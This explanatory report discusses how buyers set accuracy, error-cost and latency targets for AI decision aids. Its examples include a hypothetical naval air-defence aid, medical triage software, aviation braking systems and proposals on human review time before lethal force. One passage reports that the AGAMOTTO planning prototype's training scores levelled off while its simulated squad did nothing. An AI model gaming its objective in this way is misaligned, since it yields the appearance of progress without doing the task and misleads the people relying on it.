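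Independence is a strong assumption, and the true success rate may be higher or lower than it implies. If every step fails on the same difficult problems, the errors all fall on the same 5% of plans and the other 95% have none. If no two errors fall on the same plan, half of all plans contain one. So 95% accuracy at each step means only that between 50% and 95% of plans are free of errors. A later step, or a person, may also catch an earlier mistake. A buyer can only find out how often the whole chain works by testing it end to end.

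### Errors that copies share

Organisations often add a second opinion to guard against mistakes. If two aids were each wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of tracks. A majority vote among three such aids would be right 99.3% of the time.

Copies of one model provide none of this protection. If ten ships run the same software on the same radar data, and its output does not vary at random, all ten will mislabel any airliner that one of them mislabels. Ten officers might make different mistakes, and one of them might question the label.

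Separately trained models are better, but less so than one might hope. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result about models that differ only in the random choices made during training. If a group of such models is well calibrated, two of them disagree about as often as a single one is wrong. On the ship, two aids that were each wrong on 500 tracks would therefore disagree on about 500. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one aid is wrong in each disagreement, so each would be wrong in about 250 of them. Each aid's other 250 errors would be on tracks that the other aid also got wrong. Both would therefore be wrong on about 2.5% of tracks, ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

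The second aid would still be useful. If the officer examined the 500 disputed tracks and got them all right, the number of errors would halve. This check would miss the remaining 250, because both aids would give the same wrong answer. In their experiments, Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 models in a group misclassified.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models give different answers about the same case. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate model would approve. The applicant could reasonably ask why the bank used the model that refused the loan.

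To see how common this is, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. Within each group of 50, the models had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the models in a group did not always agree, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on those random starting values. The share of images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

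An upgrade can also change which patients are affected. For abdominal CT scans, switching to a larger model raised average accuracy from 95.2% to 95.9%. It also changed whether a group of 50 models all agreed on 5.4% of the images.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for single cases called the conflict ratio. A developer trains many models of similar accuracy and runs them all on the case. The conflict ratio is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 60 out of 200 models label an aircraft hostile and 140 label it harmless, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum, 0.5, means the models are evenly split.

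Researchers compared more than two million simple decision trees of similar accuracy on COMPAS, a well-known set of records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. For 52% of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the rest. That figure sounds worse than it is, because one differing prediction is enough to count a person as disputed. For a buyer, the more useful result is that 500 ordinarily trained models revealed conflicts for 48% of the people, so a developer does not need millions of models to find them. The researchers missed much of the conflict when they changed only the models' settings and kept the training data fixed. Retraining on random resamples of the data revealed far more.

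A high conflict ratio is a good reason to pass a case to a person. A ratio of zero is a weaker reason not to, because the models can agree on a wrong answer, and a more varied set of models might have disagreed.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the EU's AI Act requires something like this. The Act will oblige providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons", which they interpret as individual performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote the full phrase, "specific persons or groups of persons", and interpret it as a call for separate results by group. Conflict ratios are useful under either reading. The group reading is easier to satisfy, since a provider can test groups in advance but cannot know every individual on whom a customer will use the system.

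Even when an aid is 95% accurate, the chance that its label for a single aircraft is right can be far from 95%. On the ship in this example, the chance is 16% if the aid has warned and 99.95% if it has not. It changes again if the aircraft is a helicopter in heavy rain, or if a second model gives a different label. The officer can use those facts only if someone has measured how the aid performs in such cases.

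### When one figure is enough

Aggregate accuracy is easy to calculate and understand, and a developer with 50 candidate models needs some way to rank them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues distinguish comparing models, which is what most machine-learning research does, from judging whether a system is fit for a particular use. A single number can work well for comparing models and still be inadequate for judging fitness for use.

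A program might sort a company's post between two departments of similar size, where a mistake in either direction means a short walk for someone. Both kinds of letter are common, so by the formula for slices, 95% accuracy guarantees that the program sorts at least 90% of each department's post correctly. Nobody is harmed if the errors cluster on letters with bad handwriting. For this task, the more accurate of two programs is better, provided that both sorted the same post and the gap is too large to be chance.

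Raising accuracy can also help individuals. In Lockfisch and colleagues' study, using a larger model raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on both retinal scans and breast ultrasound. The share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by about 10 points for retinal scans and about 13 for ultrasound.

The defence fails in the ship example even for ranking, because accuracy puts the aid that never warns first. One fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It ranks the aids correctly, giving 95% to the one that catches 95 hostile aircraft, 73% to the one that catches half, and 50% to the one that never warns. But it counts each miss as much as 99 false alarms only because harmless aircraft are 99 times as common. If the base rate changed, that weight would change too, even though a missed aircraft would do the same harm.

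## Choosing an accuracy target

A buyer who specifies sensitivity and specificity instead of overall accuracy still has to decide how high each must be. The easiest way is to pick a familiar round number. Buyers can also compare the aid with people, weigh the consequences of each kind of error, or work back from the accident rate they will tolerate. The main European and American rules leave the number to the maker.

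### The convention of 95%

The popularity of 95% in statistics owes much to the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) discussed how to tell a real effect from a chance fluctuation. If measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, chance alone produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard deviations (a measure of spread) in 1 trial out of 20. Fisher found it "convenient" to treat larger deviations as significant, though in practice he rounded the limit to two standard deviations, which chance exceeds about once in 22 trials.

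Fisher's 1 in 20 is the share of trials with no real effect in which the test reports one anyway. On the ship, the nearest equivalent is the share of harmless aircraft that the aid flags, so Fisher's convention corresponds to a specificity of 95%, not an accuracy of 95%. The convention does not limit how many threats the aid misses. Fisher warned that small effects would still go unnoticed if there were too few data.

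The consequences of an error also differ. Fisher used the limit to decide which results to follow up, and a scientist who follows up a false lead loses some time but can repeat the experiment. At a similar error rate, the ship's officer gets 495 false alarms a month, and if the aid misses an attack, nobody can go back and correct the mistake.

No one seems to have documented how 95% became a typical accuracy requirement for AI systems. It may appeal simply because it is round and sounds nearly perfect. A conventional figure is easy to set and understand, and buyers can use it to screen early bids. But it would apply equally to a program that sorts post and one that warns of air attack, although the warning program needs a target that reflects the consequences of missing an attack.

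### Comparing the aid with people

When software takes over part of a person's work, a natural standard is that it does the work at least as well as the person. People differ in skill, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average person or the best. Suppose the ship's average officer catches 85% of hostile aircraft and the best catches 95%. An aid that catches 90% would catch more aircraft on most watches, but the best officer would do worse by deferring to it.

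The right benchmark also depends on the aid's role. In an example from the same paper, a hospital's dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software would have to outperform the dermatologists if it replaced those checks, but might not have to if it only supplemented ordinary visits to a family doctor. Triage software could be worth having even if it were less accurate than the existing procedure, because it directs scarce specialists to the patients most likely to need them. However, a buyer might demand better than human performance because people find it harder to contest a machine's decision.

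The person stays in the job when a decision aid is introduced, so the most useful comparison is between people with the aid and people without it. If an officer and an aid each catch 90 out of 100 hostile aircraft, and the officer acts whenever either one flags an aircraft, together they will catch between 90 and 100, depending on how many they both miss. An aid that caught only 60, including all ten that the officer missed, would be more valuable than one that caught 90 but missed some of those ten, though testing each aid alone would not show this.

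A human benchmark ties the accuracy target to actual performance, so a buyer can at least avoid making matters worse. But the benchmark is only as good as the conditions in which people were tested. The planners who scored 48% in DASH 3 were working outside their normal training, so beating them was a low bar. A different problem arises when experts supply the reference standard. If a test treats three radiologists' readings as the correct answers, every case in which the software is right and they are wrong counts as a software error.

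A human benchmark also gives no clear answer when the results are mixed, for example if the aid catches more hostile aircraft than the officers do but raises more false alarms. To judge whether that is an improvement, the buyer has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra hostile aircraft caught.

### Weighing the costs of errors

Decision theorists deal with mixed results by giving each kind of error a cost:

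expected cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the navy judges that one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If a false alarm costs one unit, a month of errors on the ship's 10,000 tracks costs the following:

| Aid | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 5 | 495 | 95% | 995 |
| Misses half the hostile aircraft | 50 | 450 | 95% | 5,450 |
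| Warns about every aircraft | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |
| Never warns | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10,000 |

The first two aids are equally accurate, but the errors of one do more than five times as much harm as those of the other. The most accurate aid does the most harm, slightly more than an aid that warns about everything and is wrong 99% of the time. In practice, the constant warnings would probably do more than 9,900 units of harm, because a crew that heard them all day would stop listening. The formula misses this because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful.

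A buyer can use these costs to set a target by comparing the aid with the present situation. Suppose that without an aid the crew catches 80 of the 100 hostile aircraft and raises 100 false alarms, at a cost of 2,100 units. If the crew followed the aid's output, an aid with a specificity of 95% would raise 495 false alarms. To cost less than 2,100 units, it could miss at most 16 aircraft, so its sensitivity would have to be at least 84%. With a specificity of 99%, it would raise only 99 false alarms and could miss 20 aircraft, so a sensitivity of 80% would be enough. The buyer can choose among the acceptable combinations of sensitivity and specificity after seeing what suppliers can offer.

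Costs also determine when an aid should warn. Let *p* be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Warning is cheaper when *p* is above this cut-off:

cut-off = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Given how the navy weighs misses against false alarms, the cut-off is 1/101, or just under 1%. The aid should therefore warn the officer about any aircraft whose chance of being hostile is above that. Warning about everything narrowly beats never warning in the table because the base rate is 1%, which puts an aircraft just above the cut-off even when the aid has no information about it.

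If the aid warns only when the probability of an attack exceeds 50%, it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. With well-calibrated scores, this cut-off also gives the highest accuracy, so a developer who tunes an aid for accuracy is weighting the two errors equally.

Some buyers might prefer the aid to make a recommendation only when its estimated probability of being right is at least 95%. The formula supports this cut-off if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That could be reasonable for a recommendation to fire, since a false alarm might destroy an airliner, but it would be reckless for a recommendation to take a closer look. An aid that recommends both actions needs a separate cut-off for each.

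The cut-off formula works only if the scores are well calibrated. If they are not, the developer can try different cut-offs on cases with known answers and choose the one whose errors do the least total harm. Both methods require someone to judge how harmful each type of error is. This is the greater difficulty, because few organisations have written down how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack.

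### Working back from a tolerable accident rate

Aviation engineers often start from the harm they want to prevent. They set a tolerable rate for each kind of failure, then divide that rate among the parts of the aircraft that could cause the failure.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the method to an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network examines images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs. If it finds one, the system alerts the pilots. Pai derives the network's target as follows:

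1. **Set the tolerable rate.** The pilots also look out for signs, so a failure of the alert would only slightly reduce safety. Aviation guidance classes such a failure as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Divide it among the parts.** An earlier safety assessment of the system had allotted missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights, and Pai keeps this figure. At four hours per flight, it is a tenth of the total allowance.
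3. **Convert it to a rate per sign.** An average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 failures in 10,000 for each. The system must therefore detect at least 99.98% of signs.
4. **Choose a rule for combining images.** The system examines 12 images in the time available. It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so seven misses are enough to lose it.
5. **Solve for the network.** If *m* is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is:

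P(missed sign) = sum, for k = 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The result is 2 in 10,000 when *m* is about 0.124, so a network that detects the sign in 87.6% of images would just meet the budget. Pai sets the requirement at 90% to leave a margin. At 90%, the system would miss about 1 sign in 20,000.

A network that is wrong on one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that must catch 99.98% of signs. The network's target also depends on the rule in step 4. Pai gives a range of roughly 82% to 91% per image, depending on whether the system needs five detections or seven. A buyer who demanded 95% from the network without looking at the rest of the system could reject an adequate product.

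The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so if a sign is dirty or in deep shadow in one, it is likely to be in the next too. In the worst case, the network would fail on all 12 images of the same 10% of signs. Its accuracy per image would still be 90%, but the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the budget allows.

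Pai replies that the assumption is only used to set the requirements, and that engineers must test the finished component on realistic sequences of images. This is sound as long as they test both the 99.98% requirement for whole signs and the 90% requirement for single images, and Pai's list of requirements to verify includes both.

The requirements also set no limits on false alarms. A network that reported a sign in every image would satisfy them all, but pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Pai says the omission makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be" and plans to add such limits.

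The navy could draw up a similar budget for the ship. Suppose it will tolerate one hostile aircraft in ten years getting past both the aid and the crew. The ship meets 12,000 hostile aircraft in that time, so the joint miss rate must be no more than 1 in 12,000. If the crew spots 99% of the hostile aircraft that the aid misses, the aid can miss 1 in 120, a sensitivity of about 99.2%. If the crew has come to depend on the aid and spots only half of the aircraft it misses, the aid can miss 1 in 6,000, and the sensitivity target rises to about 99.98%.

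A risk budget ties the target to actual harm and states each assumption so that others can challenge it. But someone still has to choose the starting figure by deciding that one such failure in ten years is tolerable.

### One failure in 20 demands

Industrial safety engineers have a ready-made scale with which to compare an error rate of 5%. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, are needed no more than once a year. For these, each level limits the probability that the function fails dangerously when something calls on it:

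| Level | Probability of failure must be below | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

One failure in 20 demands would fall within SIL 1, the least strict level. It would be five times the limit for SIL 2 and 500 times the limit for SIL 4.

The same 5% appears in an example from Braband and Schäbe's *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They split SIL 1's allowance of 0.1 equally between hardware failures and the AI algorithm. They then reserve half of the algorithm's 0.05 for the uncertainty from estimating its parameters on limited training data. This leaves 0.025 for the error rate itself, so the algorithm has to be at least 97.5% accurate even though its total allowance is 5%.

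The comparison with a 95% accurate aid has serious limits. A dangerous failure on demand is a miss, so the relevant measure is sensitivity rather than overall accuracy. The aid that never warns is 99% accurate but fails on every demand. The SIL limits also apply to the whole safety function, including the sensors and whatever carries out the response. The standard requires careful development methods as well as a low failure rate.

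The ship's aid also faces 100 demands a month, far more than one a year. For functions used this often, the standard sets limits on dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours. An aid with 95% sensitivity misses five hostile aircraft a month, or one every 144 hours. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the aid's failure rate would be about 700 times the SIL 1 limit.

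According to Braband and Schäbe, an assistance system normally does not need a SIL if a human can always override it. The ship's officer can always override the aid, but may have no grounds for doing so with five seconds to decide. For systems with critical consequences, Braband and Schäbe suggest adding a simpler conventional safety system that checks the AI's dangerous decisions and can block them. The standard advises against using AI at SIL 2 and above, although they argue that this passage is about AI that corrects faults in a control system.

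### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many used in medicine, education and law enforcement. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so the navy's aid would be exempt.

The Act does not say what level is appropriate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that it also does not use "accuracy" in the statistical sense. The European Commission has told standards bodies that the word means a system's ability to perform the task its makers designed it to do. A medical aid with 82% accuracy might therefore comply, while one with 99% might not.

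They identify four choices that a provider has to make before claiming compliance:

- **Metrics:** which measures to use, such as sensitivity and specificity.
- **Balance:** whether to combine the measures into one score, and with what weights.
- **Measurement:** which test cases to use, and how to estimate the uncertainty of the result.
- **Threshold:** what result is good enough.

Changing any of these decisions can change whether the same system passes. The Act requires providers to document and justify their metrics, but most providers can assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers, partly because experts in different fields disagree on acceptable error rates.

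Providers now have more time to make these choices because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Laws set numerical limits for more established technologies. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) gives the example of refrigerators, for which American law caps annual electricity use according to size. AI rules at the time mostly prescribed processes. For example, New York City required independent bias audits of hiring software but set no pass mark.

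The American rule for software that prioritises medical scans, 21 CFR 892.2080, takes a similar approach. FDA created this device category after Viz.ai applied in 2017 to market a product called ContaCT. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) identifies harms from both kinds of error. If the software fails to flag a scan with a dangerous finding, the patient may be treated late. If it flags a scan, radiologists may read other patients' scans later, and this delay is needless when the alarm is false.

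Makers must show that their software provides "effective triage", for example by reducing the time before a clinician reviews an urgent scan. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, sensitivity or specificity.

A common goal is 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Aidoc has used it for several products, and Innolitics lists the same goal for A2z Radiology AI's software that looks for blocked bowels. The FDA clears most such products by comparing them with earlier ones, so makers have good reason to reuse a goal the agency has already accepted.

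In November 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of Aidoc's software for detecting free gas in the abdomen, which can be a sign of a perforated bowel. In a test on 394 scans, sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity was 94.6%, both above the 80% goals. The average time to notification was 10.4 seconds, compared with 264.4 seconds for the previous version.

Aidoc measured that time only on scans that the software had correctly flagged. Scans in which it missed free gas produced no notification, so they did not affect the average. A fast notification also does not prove that a radiologist opened the scan sooner, which is the example of effective triage in FDA's rule. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a guide for regulatory professionals, says that makers mainly test triage software on its own, without measuring its effect on clinicians.

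A sensitivity goal of 80% can be acceptable even for a dangerous condition, because this software takes no scan out of the normal queue. If it misses a patient, that patient waits about as long as they would have without it, or somewhat longer if flagged scans go first. Software that sent patients home without a doctor's review would need a much higher sensitivity.

### Putting lives and false alarms on one scale

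Many people object to any method that treats some number of false alarms as being as bad as a death. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system is ethically controversial. Some philosophers hold that such values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure both. A buyer who agrees might set separate targets for sensitivity and specificity instead of combining them.

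The paper's answer is that separate targets do not remove the weighting, because a buyer still has to decide how strict each one should be. Aidoc's free-gas software is a good illustration. Besides its default, it has other settings that trade sensitivity against specificity, and all of them exceed 80% on both measures. The table compares the default with the two extremes, on the assumption that 5% of scans show free gas:

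| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.8% | 91.9% | 0.6 | 77 | 92.2% |
| Default | 94.2% | 94.6% | 2.9 | 52 | 94.6% |
| Most specific | 82.1% | 96.8% | 9.0 | 30 | 96.1% |

Switching from the default to the most sensitive setting would avoid about 2.3 misses and add about 26 false alarms, or about 11 false alarms for each miss avoided. A hospital that keeps the default is therefore acting as if a miss were no worse than about 11 false alarms. It is also acting as if a miss were at least as bad as about four false alarms, because it uses the default rather than the most specific setting. These figures are rough because the default and the most sensitive setting differed by only eight missed scans in Aidoc's test.

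The implied weighting also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of scans showed free gas, the most sensitive setting would add about 58 false alarms for each miss it avoided. If the hospital starts scanning healthier patients, the value it implicitly places on a miss could change even if it keeps the same setting and targets.

A 95% accuracy requirement would be a poor way to choose among the three settings in the table. Only the most specific setting would meet it, and that setting misses 18% of patients with free gas.

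Fixed minimums weight errors oddly. If the navy requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, an aid that catches 94 out of 100 hostile aircraft fails no matter how few false alarms it raises. Catching more than 95 makes no difference to whether an aid passes. A fixed minimum can be a sensible way to rule out unacceptable products, but it is a poor way to choose among the rest.

The objection is valid, since a single ratio can hide important disagreements. The people who set it are rarely the ones who suffer from a miss, and one reasonable officer might set it at 50 and another at 500. But the buyer can often choose an aid without settling on an exact figure. The aid with 95% sensitivity and specificity has 45 fewer misses and 45 more false alarms than the aid that misses half the hostile aircraft, so it is better if a miss is at all worse than a false alarm. It is better than the aid that never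 warns if a miss is more than 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Both officers' ratios are well above these thresholds, so they would choose the same aid.

When the choice changes within the range of ratios that people find reasonable, someone responsible for the ship should choose the ratio and record the reasons. Otherwise the supplier will in effect make the decision by setting the default cut-off.

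## Choosing a latency target and trading speed against accuracy

A buyer can work out a limit on response time by calculating a time budget. This means taking the time available before a decision becomes useless and subtracting the time needed for everything else that has to happen first. The machine and the person share the remaining time, which can be milliseconds or hours depending on the task.

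### A time budget for the ship

Suppose the ship's radar picks up a missile 25 km away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track, and the ship's weapons need 45 seconds to aim, fire and reach the missile:

83 − 10 − 45 = 28 seconds for the aid and the officer together

If the officer needs 15 seconds to read the recommendation, look at the track and give an order, that leaves 13 for the aid. The navy might ask for an answer within 10 seconds and keep three in reserve. A five-second limit would be stricter than this case requires, and the supplier might have to give up some accuracy to meet it.

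Small changes in the starting figures change the answer a lot. A missile first detected at 18 km arrives in 60 seconds, which leaves five seconds for the aid and the officer to share. If it is first detected at 16.5 km, they have no time left, and a faster aid cannot help. The navy would need a better radar, a quicker weapon or a response it had authorised in advance.

In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah compare the time available in an emergency with the time people take to notice a problem, react and wait for the machinery to respond. Both times vary from one emergency to the next, so they compare the full range of each, and would accept a design only if people finish too late in fewer than 0.1% of cases. When they studied accidents involving automated vehicles, they had usable data on ten rear-end collisions.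 In seven of them, the driver could not have avoided the crash by braking, because the car was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late.

Planning allows far more time. AGAMOTTO, the US Army's squad-planning prototype, has six hours to return a result. Early attempts to train it took more than eight hours. Corbett then ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed on a gaming computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. Five versions of the training finished in 2.6 to 3.8 hours, but none produced a plan that counted as mission success. In three of the five versions, the software's scores levelled off while its squad killed nobody and lost nobody.

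### When the clock starts and stops

A latency budget only works if everyone agrees when timing starts and stops. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response latency, the wait for a model's answer, from action age, the time from the observation the model used until its action takes effect. Action age includes any delay after the answer arrives.

One example comes from the video game Snake, in which the player steers a snake around a board. A model chose to turn left, which was safe at that moment. Its answer took 824 milliseconds, but the game moved the snake every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake was in a different square, and turning left killed it.

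On the ship, action age is the time from the radar reading to the crew's response. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second travels 1.25 km in the five seconds the aid takes to answer. If the aid starts with another ship's radar data that is already ten seconds old, the airliner is 3.75 km from where the aid places it by the time it answers. A requirement that limits only the aid's response time doesn't cover the age of the data, so the buyer should limit that too.

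An answer can go stale after it arrives, too. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, tested models on simulated tasks in which the right decision keeps changing, such as when to pause a call recorder because a customer is reading out card details. The application keeps applying the last answer until a new one comes. They measured the share of time for which the decision in force was correct. For a model that never makes a mistake, this share depends on the delay before each answer, L, and the average time between changes in the right decision, D:

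share of time correct = 1 − L/D

This holds as long as L is shorter than every interval between changes. If the right label for an aircraft changed every 20 seconds, a perfect aid that took five seconds to respond would show the right label 75% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Lin and Wang ran at its lowest reasoning setting, came close to this case. It was 99.9% correct when they ignored time, and it typically answered in 2.35 seconds. Its decision in force was correct only 49.5% of the time on average across situations that updated every half second to every eight seconds, and 87.5% of the time when updates came every eight seconds. The same model could therefore be too slow for one job and fast enough for another.

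### Slow answers and averages

An average response time can meet a limit that many answers miss. Suppose the ship's aid takes two seconds for 96% of tracks and 40 seconds for the other 4%. Its mean response time is 3.5 seconds and its median is two seconds, but 400 tracks a month get an answer far too late. Tail latency, the time within which a stated high share of answers arrive, can reveal these delays. The aid's 95% tail latency is still two seconds, but its 99% tail latency is 40 seconds.

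The choice of how many answers must arrive on time depends partly on how long testing takes. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark for the computer systems that run AI in cars. For driving tasks, the benchmark reports the time within which 99.9% of answers arrive. A stricter percentage needs more samples, and the group found that 99.9% captured occasional delays while keeping a test to about a day instead of weeks. For the language model in the car's infotainment system, which is not safety-critical, they chose 90%.

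The 99.9% target is thus a compromise between safety and testing time, and does not come from a tolerable accident rate. It is still much stricter than a 95% target. On the ship, it allows only ten late answers a month, while 95% would allow 500.

Late answers can cluster, as errors do. An aid may slow down when many aircraft appear at once, which is when an attack is most likely. It could give 99% of its answers on time in a month and still be late for all 100 hostile tracks. The automotive benchmark sends requests either one after another or at a steady rate, so a navy would also need to test a sudden surge.

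Developers can easily make a model faster by giving up some accuracy, for example by storing its numbers less precisely so that the computer can process them faster. To limit this loss, Shojaei and colleagues require a submitted system to keep at least 99% or 99.9% of the original model's accuracy, depending on the driving task, or 95% for the infotainment model.

### Being right and on time

The benchmark measures speed in one run and accuracy in another. Buyers often do the same, and then cannot tell how many answers were both right and on time. If *a* is the share that is right and *b* the share that is on time, the share that is both lies between these limits:

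a + b − 1 ≤ share both right and on time ≤ the smaller of a and b

If 95% of recommendations are correct and 95% arrive on time, between 90% and 95% are both. The ship's officer would go without a correct, timely answer on 500 to 1,000 tracks a month. If lateness had nothing to do with correctness, 90.25% of recommendations would be both correct and on time. In practice, hard cases may take longer and also produce more mistakes, which would make the failures overlap and bring the share closer to 95%.

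The simplest remedy is a single target that counts late answers as failures. A buyer who prefers two separate targets would have to raise both to 97.5% to guarantee 95% overall.

### A minimum for the person

A five-second maximum for the machine limits how long the officer waits for a recommendation, but does not reserve any time for the officer to consider it. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define them or set a minimum time.

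In the article, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik derives the five-second figure from two bodies of research. Studies of drivers taking over from an automated car suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Research on identifying forces in combat found that people did significantly worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Five seconds lies between the three-second minimum and the ten-second delay. Viteznik also notes that a Patriot missile crew had less than ten seconds before it shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, but does not argue that a five-second latency would have prevented this.

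The ten-second ceiling is the weaker part of the argument. When position updates arrive late, people see old data. An officer who pauses to think while the display keeps updating still sees current data, so the combat research does not show that a ten-second pause would make identification worse.

ARI would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as the devices armoured vehicles use to destroy rockets within milliseconds. The ship's response to the missile would presumably be exempt too. Commanders could also waive the minimum when operations required it. The rule would mainly cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical.

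These exceptions largely address the objection that a country that always waits five seconds could lose an exchange if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed. ARI accepts that waiting would be a disadvantage in that case, but replies that existing American air-defence systems already give their supervisors a few seconds and that many systems have communication delays anyway.

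The exceptions address most of the objection, but they also weaken the case for choosing five seconds. If the rule applies only when time is not critical, taking 10 or 20 seconds would often do little more harm than taking five. ARI replies that five seconds is a minimum, and that commanders can require more time where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. Whether five seconds is enough even as a minimum depends on the driving research.

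### What the driving studies found

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports figures similar to ARI's. In the study, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting one to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their knowledge of the cars' positions stopped improving at clip lengths of 7 to 12 seconds, but their knowledge of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. An officer's task of judging whether an aircraft is closing on the ship is more like judging the cars' speeds than their positions.

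Other experiments measured what drivers did or noticed. In one described by Lu and colleagues, few drivers with 2 seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better, which supports a 5-second minimum. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as well as those who had been driving all along.

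A driver can also know the scene and still choose the wrong action. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the clip experiment with an impending crash in some clips, and asked participants whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. People who remembered the traffic more accurately were only somewhat more likely to choose correctly.

People also differ widely in how long they take. According to EE World Online, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers in no particular hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019), a review of 129 studies, found that drivers react faster when the situation is urgent, and that reaction times vary more in situations where the average is longer. A minimum based on the average person would be too short for many others.

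Assumptions about reaction time can stay in use for decades. Sherry and Bashatah trace aviation's assumption that a pilot reacts to an autopilot failure within three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots still use it, although they know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots.

The driving studies apply only partly to the ship. A distracted driver has to take in the scene from scratch, whereas an officer may have followed an aircraft for several minutes and need less time. But the officer also has to judge whether the aid's evidence is sound, which none of these experiments tested. The studies suggest that five seconds is enough to take in part of a simple scene, but they do not show that it is enough to check a recommendation.

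### Advice that arrives after the decision

People do not always wait for an AI recommendation before deciding. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested decision support for the emergency treatment of injured children. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems worked through 12 simulated cases based on real patients. In each case, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

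Participants had no support in three cases, and in three others a display summarised the patient's information. In the remaining six, the display also made two recommendations after the report ended, one for or against a transfusion and one for or against brain surgery. The researchers simulated the aid and made it 75% accurate, so each participant received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. They told participants that the aid could make mistakes, but not how often.

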